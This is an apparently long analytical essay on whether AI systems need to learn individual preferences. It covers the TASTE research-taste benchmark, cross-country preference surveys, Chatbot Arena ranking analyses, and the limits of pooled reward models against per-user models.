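Research is harder to classify. Whether a finding is true doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but someone has to choose which experiments to run, often years before their value is clear. Researchers call skill at these choices *taste*, which suggests a preference. If taste is a preference that a subgroup of scientists happens to share, then even science depends on knowing what particular people want. But if it is knowledge of what works, scientists' opinions matter only as evidence of that.

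*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can predict which of two research proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as what research could help developers anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements two at a time. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. The correct answer for each pair is the choice of one researcher who, after the discussion, had strong confidence and scored that proposal at least two points above the other.

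The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the correct answer 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would choose it 77% of the time. They calculated the human figure from the scores of researchers who rated the same proposals but took part in a different discussion. Every other model they tested scored within the margin of error of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so a score slightly below 50% may be no different from guessing.

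The human advantage also depends on discussion. When the researchers worked alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher made with strong confidence after a discussion. The models judged the proposals without discussion. TASTE therefore shows that models trail researchers who have discussed the proposals, on pairs where at least one researcher saw a clear winner, but not that they trail a lone researcher's first impression of an arbitrary pair.

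One of the models' errors seems to come from misunderstanding what the researchers judging the proposals wanted. The instructions, which the models also read, told the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question behind it. Yet when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications suggested that this consideration had driven the prediction, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 same-question pairs. Fable 5 was 69% accurate on the other 74 pairs. A model could have avoided the error by better understanding the researchers' standard, without knowing more about AI safety.

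Examples of the researchers' earlier choices helped some models but not others. Models that had examples often used crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to favour. They had learned something about how the researchers differed, but not enough to predict new choices reliably.

The researchers' own disagreements give some idea of how much of taste is preference. Baig and colleagues recorded the paired discussions and used language models to sort the reasons for disagreement:

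| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or it was unclear how far it answered the question | 28% |
| The researchers had different expectations about what would happen, such as how well a technique would generalise, or one didn't know of earlier work | 32% |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
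| Other reasons | 19% |

Of these, only the difference in weighing is clearly a difference in preference. Suppose two researchers agree that one project has a small chance of an important result and that another will almost certainly give a minor one. They can still disagree about which to fund, and no experiment would prove either wrong. By contrast, the question of whether a technique will generalise has an answer, even if nobody knows it yet. Preference was therefore a substantial source of disagreement, but a smaller one than differences in knowledge and expectation.

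TASTE provides little evidence about such differences, because it uses pairs chosen so that researchers would tend to agree on them. A model could get every pair right by applying a single ranking to everybody, without representing any differences between researchers. The test therefore measures a shared standard within one small profession.

Other studies of research taste get different results. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses of "experimental research taste" according to which AI systems' ability to direct their own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and already exceeds that of the human experts used for comparison. The difference from TASTE may arise because experiments often give quick results, while the value of safety proposals may stay unknown for years.

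*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI agents with whole research communities. The agents were given a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which were compared with the papers that researchers in the field published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions a community would pursue than at turning them into the concrete approaches it used. In blind expert reviews, the AI proposals lagged the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. If the agents had mainly misunderstood what the community cared about, the larger gap should have been in the choice of direction. The results fit better with a lack of knowledge about what works.

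*SoundnessBench* (2026) points to a weakness in models' knowledge too. It tests whether models can tell if the method in a machine-learning proposal is valid, which doesn't depend on a reviewer's preferences, and finds that they are persistently too optimistic.

Hall and Myers found a different pattern in political science. In their test, the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This need not conflict with *IdeaTaste*, since a model can identify the topics a field will pursue without finding a better question than one of its leading scholars did. But preferences may matter more in political science, because whether a political question is worth asking depends partly on what people care about.

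On this evidence, research judgement is a weak example of a personal task. Most of it seems to be knowledge of what will work and standards that a field shares, with a smaller part that varies between researchers. Work for a specific client, such as designing a kitchen or advising someone whether to settle a lawsuit, supports Premise 2 better.

### Whether capability should come first

Some people accept that many tasks are personal but think developers should leave them until later. Gârbacea sets out this objection in her own paper. The argument is that while models still have basic gaps in reasoning, factual accuracy and task performance, closing those gaps should take priority over personalization.

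She replies that the two goals don't compete, because developers can adapt a capable model to each user by adjusting a small number of its parameters, which takes few extra resources. More fundamentally, she argues that in many uses a model that can't adapt to a user's expertise or way of communicating fails that user, "regardless of its benchmark scores".

The answer about resources is persuasive for computing, though a laboratory may still have to choose which problem its researchers work on. The claim that personalization is part of performance is right about personal tasks. An accurate explanation of a diagnosis still fails if the patient can't follow it. The claim doesn't apply to a proof, and it applies less to work with shared standards. The objection is also right that adaptation often depends on underlying ability. A tutor who doesn't understand calculus can't teach it well to any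 beginner, nervous or confident.

Both sides are arguing about what developers should work on first, not what AGI requires. Developers could reasonably leave personalization until last, but a system that had to tutor unaided would still need to recognise when two pupils want different lessons.

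## How much preferences differ between people, groups and domains

Premise 3, that people differ too much for an averaged preference model to suffice, is false if people hardly differ. If they do differ, what a model has to learn depends on how much of the difference is between groups and how much is within them. If every lecturer wanted blunt advice and every student wanted gentle advice, a model would only need to know someone's profession. But if lecturers differ from one another almost as much as they differ from students, knowing the profession helps little, and the model has to learn about the individual.

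### Dividing variation between groups and within them

Statisticians measure how widely scores are spread by their *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. When people belong to groups, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

Var(X) = Var(m<sub>G</sub>) + E[Var(X | G)]

Here X is a person's score, G is the person's group and m<sub>G</sub> is that group's average. The first term, the *between-group variance*, measures how far the group averages lie from the overall mean. The second, the *within-group variance*, is the variance inside each group, averaged over the groups. R², the share of the total variance that group membership accounts for, is the between-group variance divided by the total variance.

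Suppose researchers score how blunt people like advice to be. Half of the sample are lecturers, who average 6, and half are students, who average 4. The standard deviation within each group is 3, so the within-group variance is 3 squared, or 9. Both averages lie one point from the overall mean of 5, so the between-group variance is 1. The total variance is 10, and the difference between lecturers and students accounts for 10% of it.

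The best guess for a stranger's score is 5, with a typical error of √10, or about 3.16 points. Learning that the stranger is a lecturer changes the best guess to 6 but only reduces the typical error to 3, a drop of about 5%. In general, knowing someone's group reduces the error to √(1 − R²) of its original size, where R² is the share of the variance that group membership accounts for. Halving the error would therefore require group membership to account for 75% of the variance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the student wants blunter advice than the lecturer in about a third of random pairings.

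### What surveys find across countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk and colleagues, 2018) describes the Global Preference Survey, which measured economic preferences in about 80,000 people from 76 countries. To measure patience, interviewers offered a choice between a sum today and a larger sum in twelve months, then raised or lowered the later sum depending on the answer. Five such questions narrowed down how large the later sum had to be for the person to wait. The researchers combined this result with the person's own rating of their patience, using the weights that best predicted real choices in an earlier experiment. They measured willingness to take risks, return favours, punish unfairness and give to good causes in similar ways, and added one question about trust.

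Differences between countries accounted for from 7.0% of the variance in punishing unfairness to 13.5% of the variance in patience. The average was about 10%, as in the example of the lecturers and students.

Falk and colleagues compared all 2,850 pairs of countries on each preference measure and found that between 78% and 83% of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. With about 1,000 respondents per country, a difference of little more than a tenth of a standard deviation is enough to reach that level, so most pairs of countries can differ significantly on average even though a person's country is a weak guide to that person's preferences.

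Preferences are somewhat easier to predict with more detail about a person's background. Country, age, gender and self-rated skill at mathematics together accounted for 11% to 17% of the variance, and replacing country with the region within it raised this to between 17% and 22%. The effect of a trait can also depend on where someone lives. In OECD countries, which are mostly rich, middle-aged people were the most patient, while elsewhere patience declined with age. A model that learned the age pattern from rich countries would therefore make wrong predictions about the patience of young adults in many others.

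These shares understate how much country matters, because people often answer the same question differently on different days. This noise inflates the variance within a country but largely cancels out in the average of 1,000 people. Test-retest correlations, which compare the same people's answers on two occasions, are typically between 0.5 and 0.6 for questions like these. If 50% to 60% of the measured variance is stable, country accounts for 17% to 20% of the stable part. Falk and colleagues are confident that the true share is no higher than 50%.

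Research on values, the broad principles that people say guide their lives, gives a similar result. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analysed three datasets: students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359), and representative samples from 62 countries (84,887). Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and took this to refute strong claims that culture determines values. Only values about conformity seemed likely to be shared within a culture but differ between cultures. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018), country explained on average only 2% to 12% of the differences between individuals. Across more than 50 countries, people rank benevolence, independence and concern for everyone's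 welfare highest, and power and tradition lowest.

An averaged model could learn that shared ranking, which counts against premise 3. But people who share a value may disagree about what it requires. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier research in which Turkish respondents valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less strongly. Within Turkey, people who cared more about equality in the abstract were slightly less likely to support it between the sexes. In their first study, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, most of them students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The behaviours participants named differed between the countries and varied a great deal within each. In a second study with 677 people, participants could match behaviours to the right values even when only people from another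 country had named them. So a system that knows only that someone values equality, or protecting the environment, can't tell which action the person has in mind.

Another way to compare groups is to calculate how far their answers overlap. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) used 22 measures of values, moral attitudes and trust, with answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries. It compared groups by gender, age, education, income, religion and country, and found that the average overlap between two groups was above 90%. Yemenis trusted science more than Americans did, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance, yet their answers overlapped by 80%. Countries differed more than the other kinds of group, and the overlap was smallest on personal and sexual morality.

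Groups can overlap heavily even when the people within them disagree. If two countries were each split evenly over divorce, their views would overlap completely, yet half of each population would disagree with the other half. All of these surveys point to small differences between groups and much larger ones within them, which supports premise 3 more strongly for individuals than for cultures.

### What people ask of AI

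The PRISM survey gives more direct evidence of what people want from a chatbot than data on patience and benevolence do. It covered 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) from 75 countries. For one question, they described in two to five sentences how an AI model should always behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the answers by the values they mentioned.

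Truthfulness came first, at 49%, followed by friendly helpfulness at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted the consensus of experts, with sources. A few wanted it to state unpopular facts that they thought political correctness suppressed. An answer that gave the expert consensus on a disputed medical treatment might satisfy the second group but look like censorship to the third.

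Some respondents' requests conflicted. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. One respondent hoped to feel as if they were talking to a real person, and another called the idea "very creepy". Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such preferences. Their data clearly show that people ask for different things, but are weaker evidence that one model couldn't satisfy most of them. An assistant can cite sources, admit uncertainty and be polite together. Many respondents also attached conditions, for example that the AI should never sound human unless asked. By following that rule, a model with one fixed policy could satisfy both people who want a human manner and people who don't, provided that those who want it say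 so.

The percentages are also weak evidence of what people would reject. The answers averaged about 40 words and recorded whatever came to mind first, as the paper acknowledges, so the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the apparent variety may come from the coding.

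Demographic differences were modest here too. In exploratory analyses, men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for friendly helpfulness, and people with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. If roughly 29% of women and 17% of men ask for friendliness, the best guess for any given man or woman is still that they won't.

### Whether chatbot users share a ranking

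On Chatbot Arena, users submit a request, see replies from two language models and vote for the better one. The site pools the votes into one global ranking. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) asked how well that ranking fits individual users. From a public dataset of 13,383 users and 20 models, they selected the 115 users who had cast at least 25 votes and ranked the models from each user's own votes. They then measured the correlation between each user's ranking and the global one, where 1 means the two rankings are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

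Gârbacea and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to each user's votes and found an average correlation of 0.04 with the global ranking, with 57% of users below 0.1. They conclude that the global ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. Taken at face value, the average correlation would be the best available evidence for premise 3, since it would mean that we can learn practically nothing about a person's taste from the average.

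But the same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43 under Elo, the rating system used in chess. Every model starts with the same rating, and each vote moves points from the loser to the winner. Each user's ratings came only from that user's votes, and the equal starting ratings contained no information about other people's preferences. This rules out Gârbacea and colleagues' suggestion that Elo smooths users' rankings toward the aggregate and so hides their differences. The agreement with the global ranking must have been in the votes, and the Bradley–Terry rankings failed to recover it.

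The most likely reason is that each user cast too few votes. Users submitted 59 different requests on average. If each request led to one vote between two of the 20 models, each model appeared about six times per user, and only two or three times for someone with 25 votes. The Bradley–Terry method is unreliable with so little data. If a model wins its only two comparisons, a higher score always fits its record better, so it has no finite best-fitting score. A couple of lucky wins can therefore put a weak model at the top of a user's ranking.

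Noise probably lowers the Elo figure as well. As a rough illustration, suppose that all users have the same tastes and their votes differ only by chance, and that the models' true win rates against a typical opponent have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With six comparisons per model, the chance error in each observed win rate would be about 20 points, and a user's ranking would correlate with the true one at about 0.6. With two or three comparisons, the correlation would be about 0.4. The observed average of 0.43 is therefore close to what could happen if all users had the same tastes, although a wider spread of true win rates would leave more room for real differences in taste.

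One could separate noise from taste by randomly splitting each user's votes in half and ranking the models from each half. If the two rankings match each other much better than either matches the global ranking, the user has a distinctive taste. If they match each other as poorly as they match the global ranking, there are too few votes to tell. Averaging over 115 users makes the average correlation more precise, but it doesn't make any single user's ranking more reliable.

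Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict users' rankings from the topics and style of their requests. This cut the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with giving everyone the average scores. The improvement suggests that users' rankings aren't pure noise, since their requests shouldn't predict noise. But the researchers tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose the predictor's design based on its performance on those same users, which makes the results look better than they would be for new users.

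Even a real difference between two people's rankings may not reflect a difference in taste. A programmer and a novelist may rank models differently because one model writes better code and another writes better dialogue. Each might agree with the other's ranking if they made the same requests. A model of average preferences could account for this by identifying the type of request, without any information about the user.

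### Inferring a person's preference from the group's

Assuming that a person has their group's average preference is an example of the *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about groups. It is also a mistake to assume that two traits correlated across groups are correlated across individuals. In the Global Preference Survey, people in countries with higher average altruism also tended to be more willing, on average, to return favours, with a correlation of 0.71. That doesn't show that more altruistic people within a country are more willing to return favours, which researchers would have to test by comparing individuals.

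In 2023, Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographic information helps a model predict how individual annotators will judge the toxicity of online comments. They added components that let the model learn what annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation had in common, but this didn't significantly improve its predictions. In a 2025 follow-up, they trained language models on five sets of subjective judgements. Demographic information seemed to help, but mostly because the combination of traits let the models identify particular annotators, whose habits they had learned.

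This result is expected if demographic groups account for only a small share of the variance. Group averages can still help. An assistant that knows only a user's country will do slightly better with that country's average than with the world average, but it should abandon that guess when the user's own choices contradict it.

### Whether preferences carry over between domains

One person's preferences may also differ between domains of life. Attitudes to risk are the best-studied case. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, choosing where to eat. Both would enjoy a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have an even chance of getting a table there. The popular restaurant is therefore the better bet on average. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre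 one to be safe. To book the right table, an assistant would need to account for each person's attitude to risk as well as how much they like each restaurant.

If Kate were equally cautious about everything, the assistant could apply what it had learned about her choice of restaurants to her pension. *How general are risk preferences?* compared the same employees' choices of health, disability and other insurance with how they invested their retirement savings. People who took more risk than their colleagues in one domain tended to take more in others, and this consistency appeared substantial across the five kinds of insurance. In research with more than 1,500 participants, Universität Basel likewise reported that willingness to take risks varies between domains, but that each person also has a general level that stays stable over time, somewhat like IQ.

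Estimates of a person's risk attitudes depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled data from over 575,000 people on more than 350 measures of risk preference. People's reports of their willingness to take risks, and of how often they did risky things, were more stable over time than their choices in behavioural tasks such as gambles. Stability also depended on the domain and the person's age. Different measures agreed poorly with one another, so someone who appears cautious on one may appear bold on another.

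A system that has learned how someone feels about risk in one domain can therefore make a useful guess about how they feel about it in a similar domain, but should be much less confident about very different ones. How far a preference carries over between domains is part of how preferences vary. An averaged preference model could learn some of this, since the pattern may be similar for most people.

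### Whether there is a stable preference to learn

A more basic objection is that people may often have no settled preference for a system to discover. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to compare two kinds of bet, one with a high chance of winning a small sum and the other with a low chance of winning a large one. For instance, an 80% chance of £5 and a 10% chance of £40 are both worth £4 on average. Many people chose the likelier bet but put a higher price on the other, so their preference depended on how the experimenter asked. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when they need one instead of recalling one they already have.

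Pedroni (2017) reports that people's risk preferences varied with the method used to measure them, partly because people used different strategies for different tasks. The paper suggests that people may construct their risk preferences while they are being measured. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that behaviour can create preferences as well as express them. For example, a music service may partly create the tastes it later predicts, because people can come to like the music it recommends by listening to it.

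If this objection held for all preferences, it would seriously weaken premise 3, because much of the apparent difference between people would come from how and when they were asked. But constructed preferences needn't be random. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants tended to reverse their preferences in the same direction, so someone who knows about the effect can predict that a question about price will favour the long shot. More generally, a good predictor can treat the wording of a question as part of the context. The objection is stronger against a system that measures a person's preferences once, stores the result and applies it everywhere.

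Random inconsistency is a harder limit, since no predictor can overcome it. The *noise ceiling* is the highest accuracy any predictor can reach given how inconsistently people answer. Suppose people who face the same choices twice repeat their answer 80% of the time. The ceiling then depends on how their inconsistency is spread across questions. If they have an 89% chance of choosing their usual option on every question, they will repeat about 80% of their answers, and a predictor that always names the usual option will be right 89% of the time. If they are instead certain about 60% of the questions and choose at random between two options on the rest, they will also repeat 80% of their answers, but no predictor can be right more than 80% of the time. A model that scores 78% could improve by about 11 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second.

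The test-retest correlation of a score such as patience limits how well a person's next answer can be predicted. If the correlation is 0.5 to 0.6, even perfect knowledge of the person's stable preference would account for only 50% to 60% of the variance in that answer. This assumes that the noise on the two occasions is independent and that the person's preference hasn't changed in between.

### Learning about groups and learning about individuals

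These figures let us compare how useful different kinds of knowledge are. The shares for country and background come from Falk and colleagues. The last two rows follow from test-retest correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 for single questions. Scores that combine several questions are probably somewhat more reliable.

| What the predictor knows | Share of variance explained | Typical error, if knowing nothing is 100 |
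|---|---|---|
| Only the world average | 0% | 100 |
| Country | 7–14% | 93–96 |
| Region, age, gender and self-rated mathematics skill | 17–22% | 88–91 |
| The person's own answer on one earlier occasion | 25–36% | 80–87 |
| The person's stable preference, exactly | 50–60% | 63–71 |

One earlier answer from a person, though noisy, predicts their next answer better than their region, age, gender and mathematics skill combined. The comparison slightly favors the earlier answer because it was to the same question, and an assistant more often has to predict a new choice from different ones. But an assistant can also observe many choices by the same user, while it learns the user's country only once.

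This means the factual half of premise 3 is largely right about individuals but much weaker about demographic subgroups. An averaged model misses a good deal of real variation in what people prefer, and giving it everyone's nationality, age and gender would recover only a modest part of that variation. It is therefore more important to learn how people differ within a group than how the average German differs from the average Brazilian.

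The surveys compared people by country, age, gender, education, income and religion. Other groupings, such as profession or political camp, may be more informative, but the surveys offer little evidence about them. On a question that divides political parties, party membership may account for far more than 10% of the variance. People with the same training can still have different preferences, as some of the disagreements among the AI safety researchers in the TASTE experiment showed.

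Developers can also group people by what they choose instead of by who they are. Music services do this when they recommend what listeners with similar histories have enjoyed. Such groups account for more of the variance almost by construction, because shared preferences define them. But a system needs data on some of a new user's choices before it can place that user in a group.

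## Averaged models, individual models and asking

People's preferences could vary as much as the surveys suggest, and an averaged preference model might still serve most of them tolerably well. That depends on what the model learns from people who disagree. The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns score gaps into probabilities of choice, also works in reverse. If a share p of the recorded choices favours answer A over answer B, the best-fitting scores satisfy

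r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

With two answers, the share of votes is therefore all that a single reward model can learn about a mixed population.

### Votes and satisfaction

Suppose 60% of an assistant's users mildly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones. The table rates their satisfaction out of 10.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (60% of users) | 7 | 6 |
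| Minority (40% of users) | 3 | 8 |
| Average satisfaction | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Share of votes | 60% | 40% |

If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the reward model scores the short answer about 0.4 higher, and training then favours short answers. Yet long answers would give more satisfaction on average, because the minority loses 5 points with a short answer, while the majority loses only 1 with a long one.

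An assistant that knew each user's group would average 7.4, which is 2 points better than always giving short answers. But switching everyone to long answers would gain 1.4 of those points, so only the remaining 0.6 requires treating users differently.

The example assumes that people vote consistently even when they hardly care. If they instead chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with these ratings as scores, the majority would pick the short answer only 73% of the time and the minority would pick the long one 99% of the time. The long answer would then win 56% of the votes. So if people vote less consistently when their preferences are weak, their votes carry some information about how strong those preferences are.

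*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooled preference learning ranks any number of options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from students, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. The assistant therefore learns to leave it out. The majority has slightly less to read, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

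Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooled learning does generally rank the options by average satisfaction if the differences between people are spread in the same way across all the options. But nobody can check this from the votes alone. If the minority rated short answers 7 instead of 3, everyone would vote exactly as before, yet short answers would be better on average, by 7.0 to 6.8. No method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

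Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend this impossibility result to people whose choices are noisy. They also describe "mediocrity promotion", in which pooled learning favours an option that nobody likes much. Three equally common types of reader rate summaries as follows:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
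| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries tie for the highest average satisfaction, at 1.33, but medium summaries narrowly win the Borda count, with 50.3% of the votes against each rival. If the three lengths start out equally likely and the penalty strength is 0.1, as in the earlier example of direct and careful answers, a model trained on the votes gives medium summaries about 36% of the time. A model trained on average satisfaction would give them less than 2% of the time. The harm here comes more from losing nearly all information about what readers value than from a strong push toward the middle.

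The winner can also depend on which answers the developers compared. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two wins, even though nobody's preferences change.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* reports a similar weakness in rankings of language models. In simulations based on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a large group of users could prefer a lower-ranked model to every model near the top of a Bradley–Terry ranking.

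These results show that pooled votes can select the wrong single policy, but a better single policy may exist. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes one option, a model that presents the whole range of reasonable answers. For the users in the first table, such a model might give a two-line summary followed by the detail, which would probably satisfy most of both groups. The approach works less well when only one alternative can be chosen, as when an assistant has to book one restaurant.

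### Gârbacea's case against averaging

Gârbacea argues that developers should stop training models on averaged preferences, partly on the basis of Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She acknowledges that it doesn't apply directly to reward models, but concludes from it that every way of combining preferences favours some people over others.

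A user may be in the minority on formality, detail and style, in which case an averaged model suits that user badly in all three respects. If each of these preferences splits 60 to 40 and they are independent, only about 22% of people are in the majority on all three. She calls the result "preference mediocrity", a reward signal that is less than ideal for nearly everyone. As evidence that adapting to individual users helps, she cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a set of personalized language tasks.

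She considers the objection that averaged models are good enough. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and if most are satisfied, personalization may not be worth its cost and risk. She replies that satisfied users have never tried the alternative and that overall satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. The point about minorities is strong, as the Pell Grant example shows. The point about untried alternatives is weaker, because it would apply to any product that someone could imagine improving and because it sets a higher standard than premise 3, which requires only human-level work.

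Another objection is that society needs shared standards. If every user's model behaves differently, regulators can't easily audit the models and nobody knows what to expect from them. Gârbacea calls the choice between personalization and shared standards a false dichotomy, because her "bounded personalization" keeps commitments to accuracy and safety the same for everyone. She adds that averaged systems already behave inconsistently across users and contexts.

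But she leaves open where the boundaries should lie, and auditors would still have to check that the fixed commitments hold for many kinds of user. The objection is also about what developers should release. A system that can adapt to each user could still follow one policy for all of them.

### How an individual model works

A separate reward model for every user would need a great deal of data from each one. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, avoid this by assuming that people judge answers by the same features but weigh them differently. They write person h's reward for answer y to request x as

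r<sub>h</sub>(x, y) = w<sub>h1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>(x, y) + … + w<sub>hd</sub>φ<sub>d</sub>(x, y).

Each φ measures one feature of the answer, each w is the weight this person gives that feature, and d is the number of features. A negative weight means the person dislikes the feature.

For example, we can score the two replies to the panicking speaker on two features, directness and reassurance. Say the blunt reply scores 2 for directness and 0 for reassurance, and the warm reply scores 1 and 2. The lecturer's weights are 2 and −0.5, so the blunt reply gets 4 points and the warm one gets 1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the lecturer picks the blunt reply 95% of the time. The first-time speaker's weights are 0.5 and 1, so the blunt reply gets 1 point and the warm one gets 2.5, and this person picks the warm reply 82% of the time.

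For a new user, the system knows the features but must infer the weights from choices:

1. The user picks the warm reply over the blunt one. Reassurance probably has more than half the weight of directness, but the user might also simply dislike directness.
2. Offered two equally reassuring replies, the user picks the more direct one. Directness therefore probably has a positive weight.
3. The user gives up one point of directness to gain one of reassurance. Reassurance probably matters more.

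Three choices have narrowed the possibilities to people much like the first-time speaker. Because people are inconsistent, the system treats each choice as evidence and uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the most probable weights.

In practice, the system learns the features from many raters' comparisons, labelled by rater, without anyone naming them. It then keeps the features fixed for new users. Barreto and colleagues tested this on simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten choices from a new rater, a model with 32 learned features correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance with the same ten choices in their prompts.

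In another comparison, which bears directly on premise 3, the researchers adjusted only the final layer of an averaged reward model to fit each new rater. The adjusted model did no better than the original, which suggests that training on pooled choices had not produced the features that distinguish people. This is weaker evidence about humans because the raters were simulated, and people seldom choose answers by counting adverbs. When the researchers used other reward models to simulate the users, the individual method matched or clearly beat the averaged one in most cases.

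Barreto and colleagues also derive a limit on how accurately a model can estimate its error for new users. With a fixed number of raters, some uncertainty remains no matter how many choices each one makes. For a given total number of choices, their formula favours many raters making few choices each. By that reasoning, thousands more judgements from OpenAI's 40 or so contractors would reveal less about how people in general differ than the same number from thousands of people.

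Poddar, Wan and colleagues, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a hidden user type instead. One network takes a few of a person's choices and estimates their type, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. The reward model then takes the type as an input. A type is a list of numbers, but two named types are enough to show the reasoning. Suppose 40% of users prefer long answers, the rest prefer short ones, and everyone picks their preferred length 90% of the time. If a new user picks a long answer, the probability that they prefer long answers rises from 40% to 86%. A second long choice raises it to 98%.

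Hidden types can capture patterns that a weighted sum misses, such as someone who likes jokes only in short answers. But they make users harder to compare, because choices show only the gaps between scores, and the model may assign much larger scores for one user than another. Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing an answer's raw score with the probability that the user would prefer it to other answers. Their method predicted preferences 10–25% better than earlier methods.

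Neither approach is clearly better. On one shared dataset, Barreto and colleagues measured 61.61% accuracy for their approach, while the reported accuracy for the hidden-types approach was 61.49%.

### Measured gains and costs

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. Two have artificial users. One of these gives its users directly opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, and the other uses eight existing reward models in place of people. The third dataset contains five human annotators' judgements of summaries of Reddit posts.

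On the artificial datasets, individual models did much better than a single averaged one. A separate reward model for each user performed well, and a model that also learned from what users had in common improved on it by up to 6%. On the human data, nearly all the methods performed about equally well. At least one of the five annotators dissented on 49% of the items, but the majority's choice still matched each annotator's own choice between 81% and 87% of the time.

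This counts against premise 3, at least for summaries. Averaging worked well for the only real people in the comparison, though they were five prolific annotators who judged one kind of text and aren't representative of humanity.

One artificial user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. For this user, the averaged model failed, the separate model worked well, and the model with shared learning was only partly successful. So the method with the best average accuracy wasn't the best for the user with the most unusual tastes.

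A method that learned how to learn from small samples needed only 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user to come close to a model trained on that user's full record. Copying the reward model of the most similar existing user barely improved on the averaged model.

Training a reward model further on individual users' preferences can also make it worse at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers. When Dong and colleagues did this, the model's scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% after training on the artificial datasets but stayed roughly stable after training on the human data. The tests measured the reward model's judgements, not the behaviour of an assistant trained with it. The decline came from retraining, so a system that asks the user and leaves its model unchanged might avoid it.

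### When a question beats a guess

Asking is the most serious alternative to learning about people in advance. Decision theorists measure the *value of information* as the expected improvement from acting after a reply instead of before it. In the 60/40 example, giving everyone long answers produces an average satisfaction of 6.8, and asking first raises it to 7.4 if the replies are reliable. The question is therefore worth asking if the time and irritation reduce the user's satisfaction by less than 0.6 points. If the assistant would otherwise give everyone short answers, the gain from asking is 2 points.

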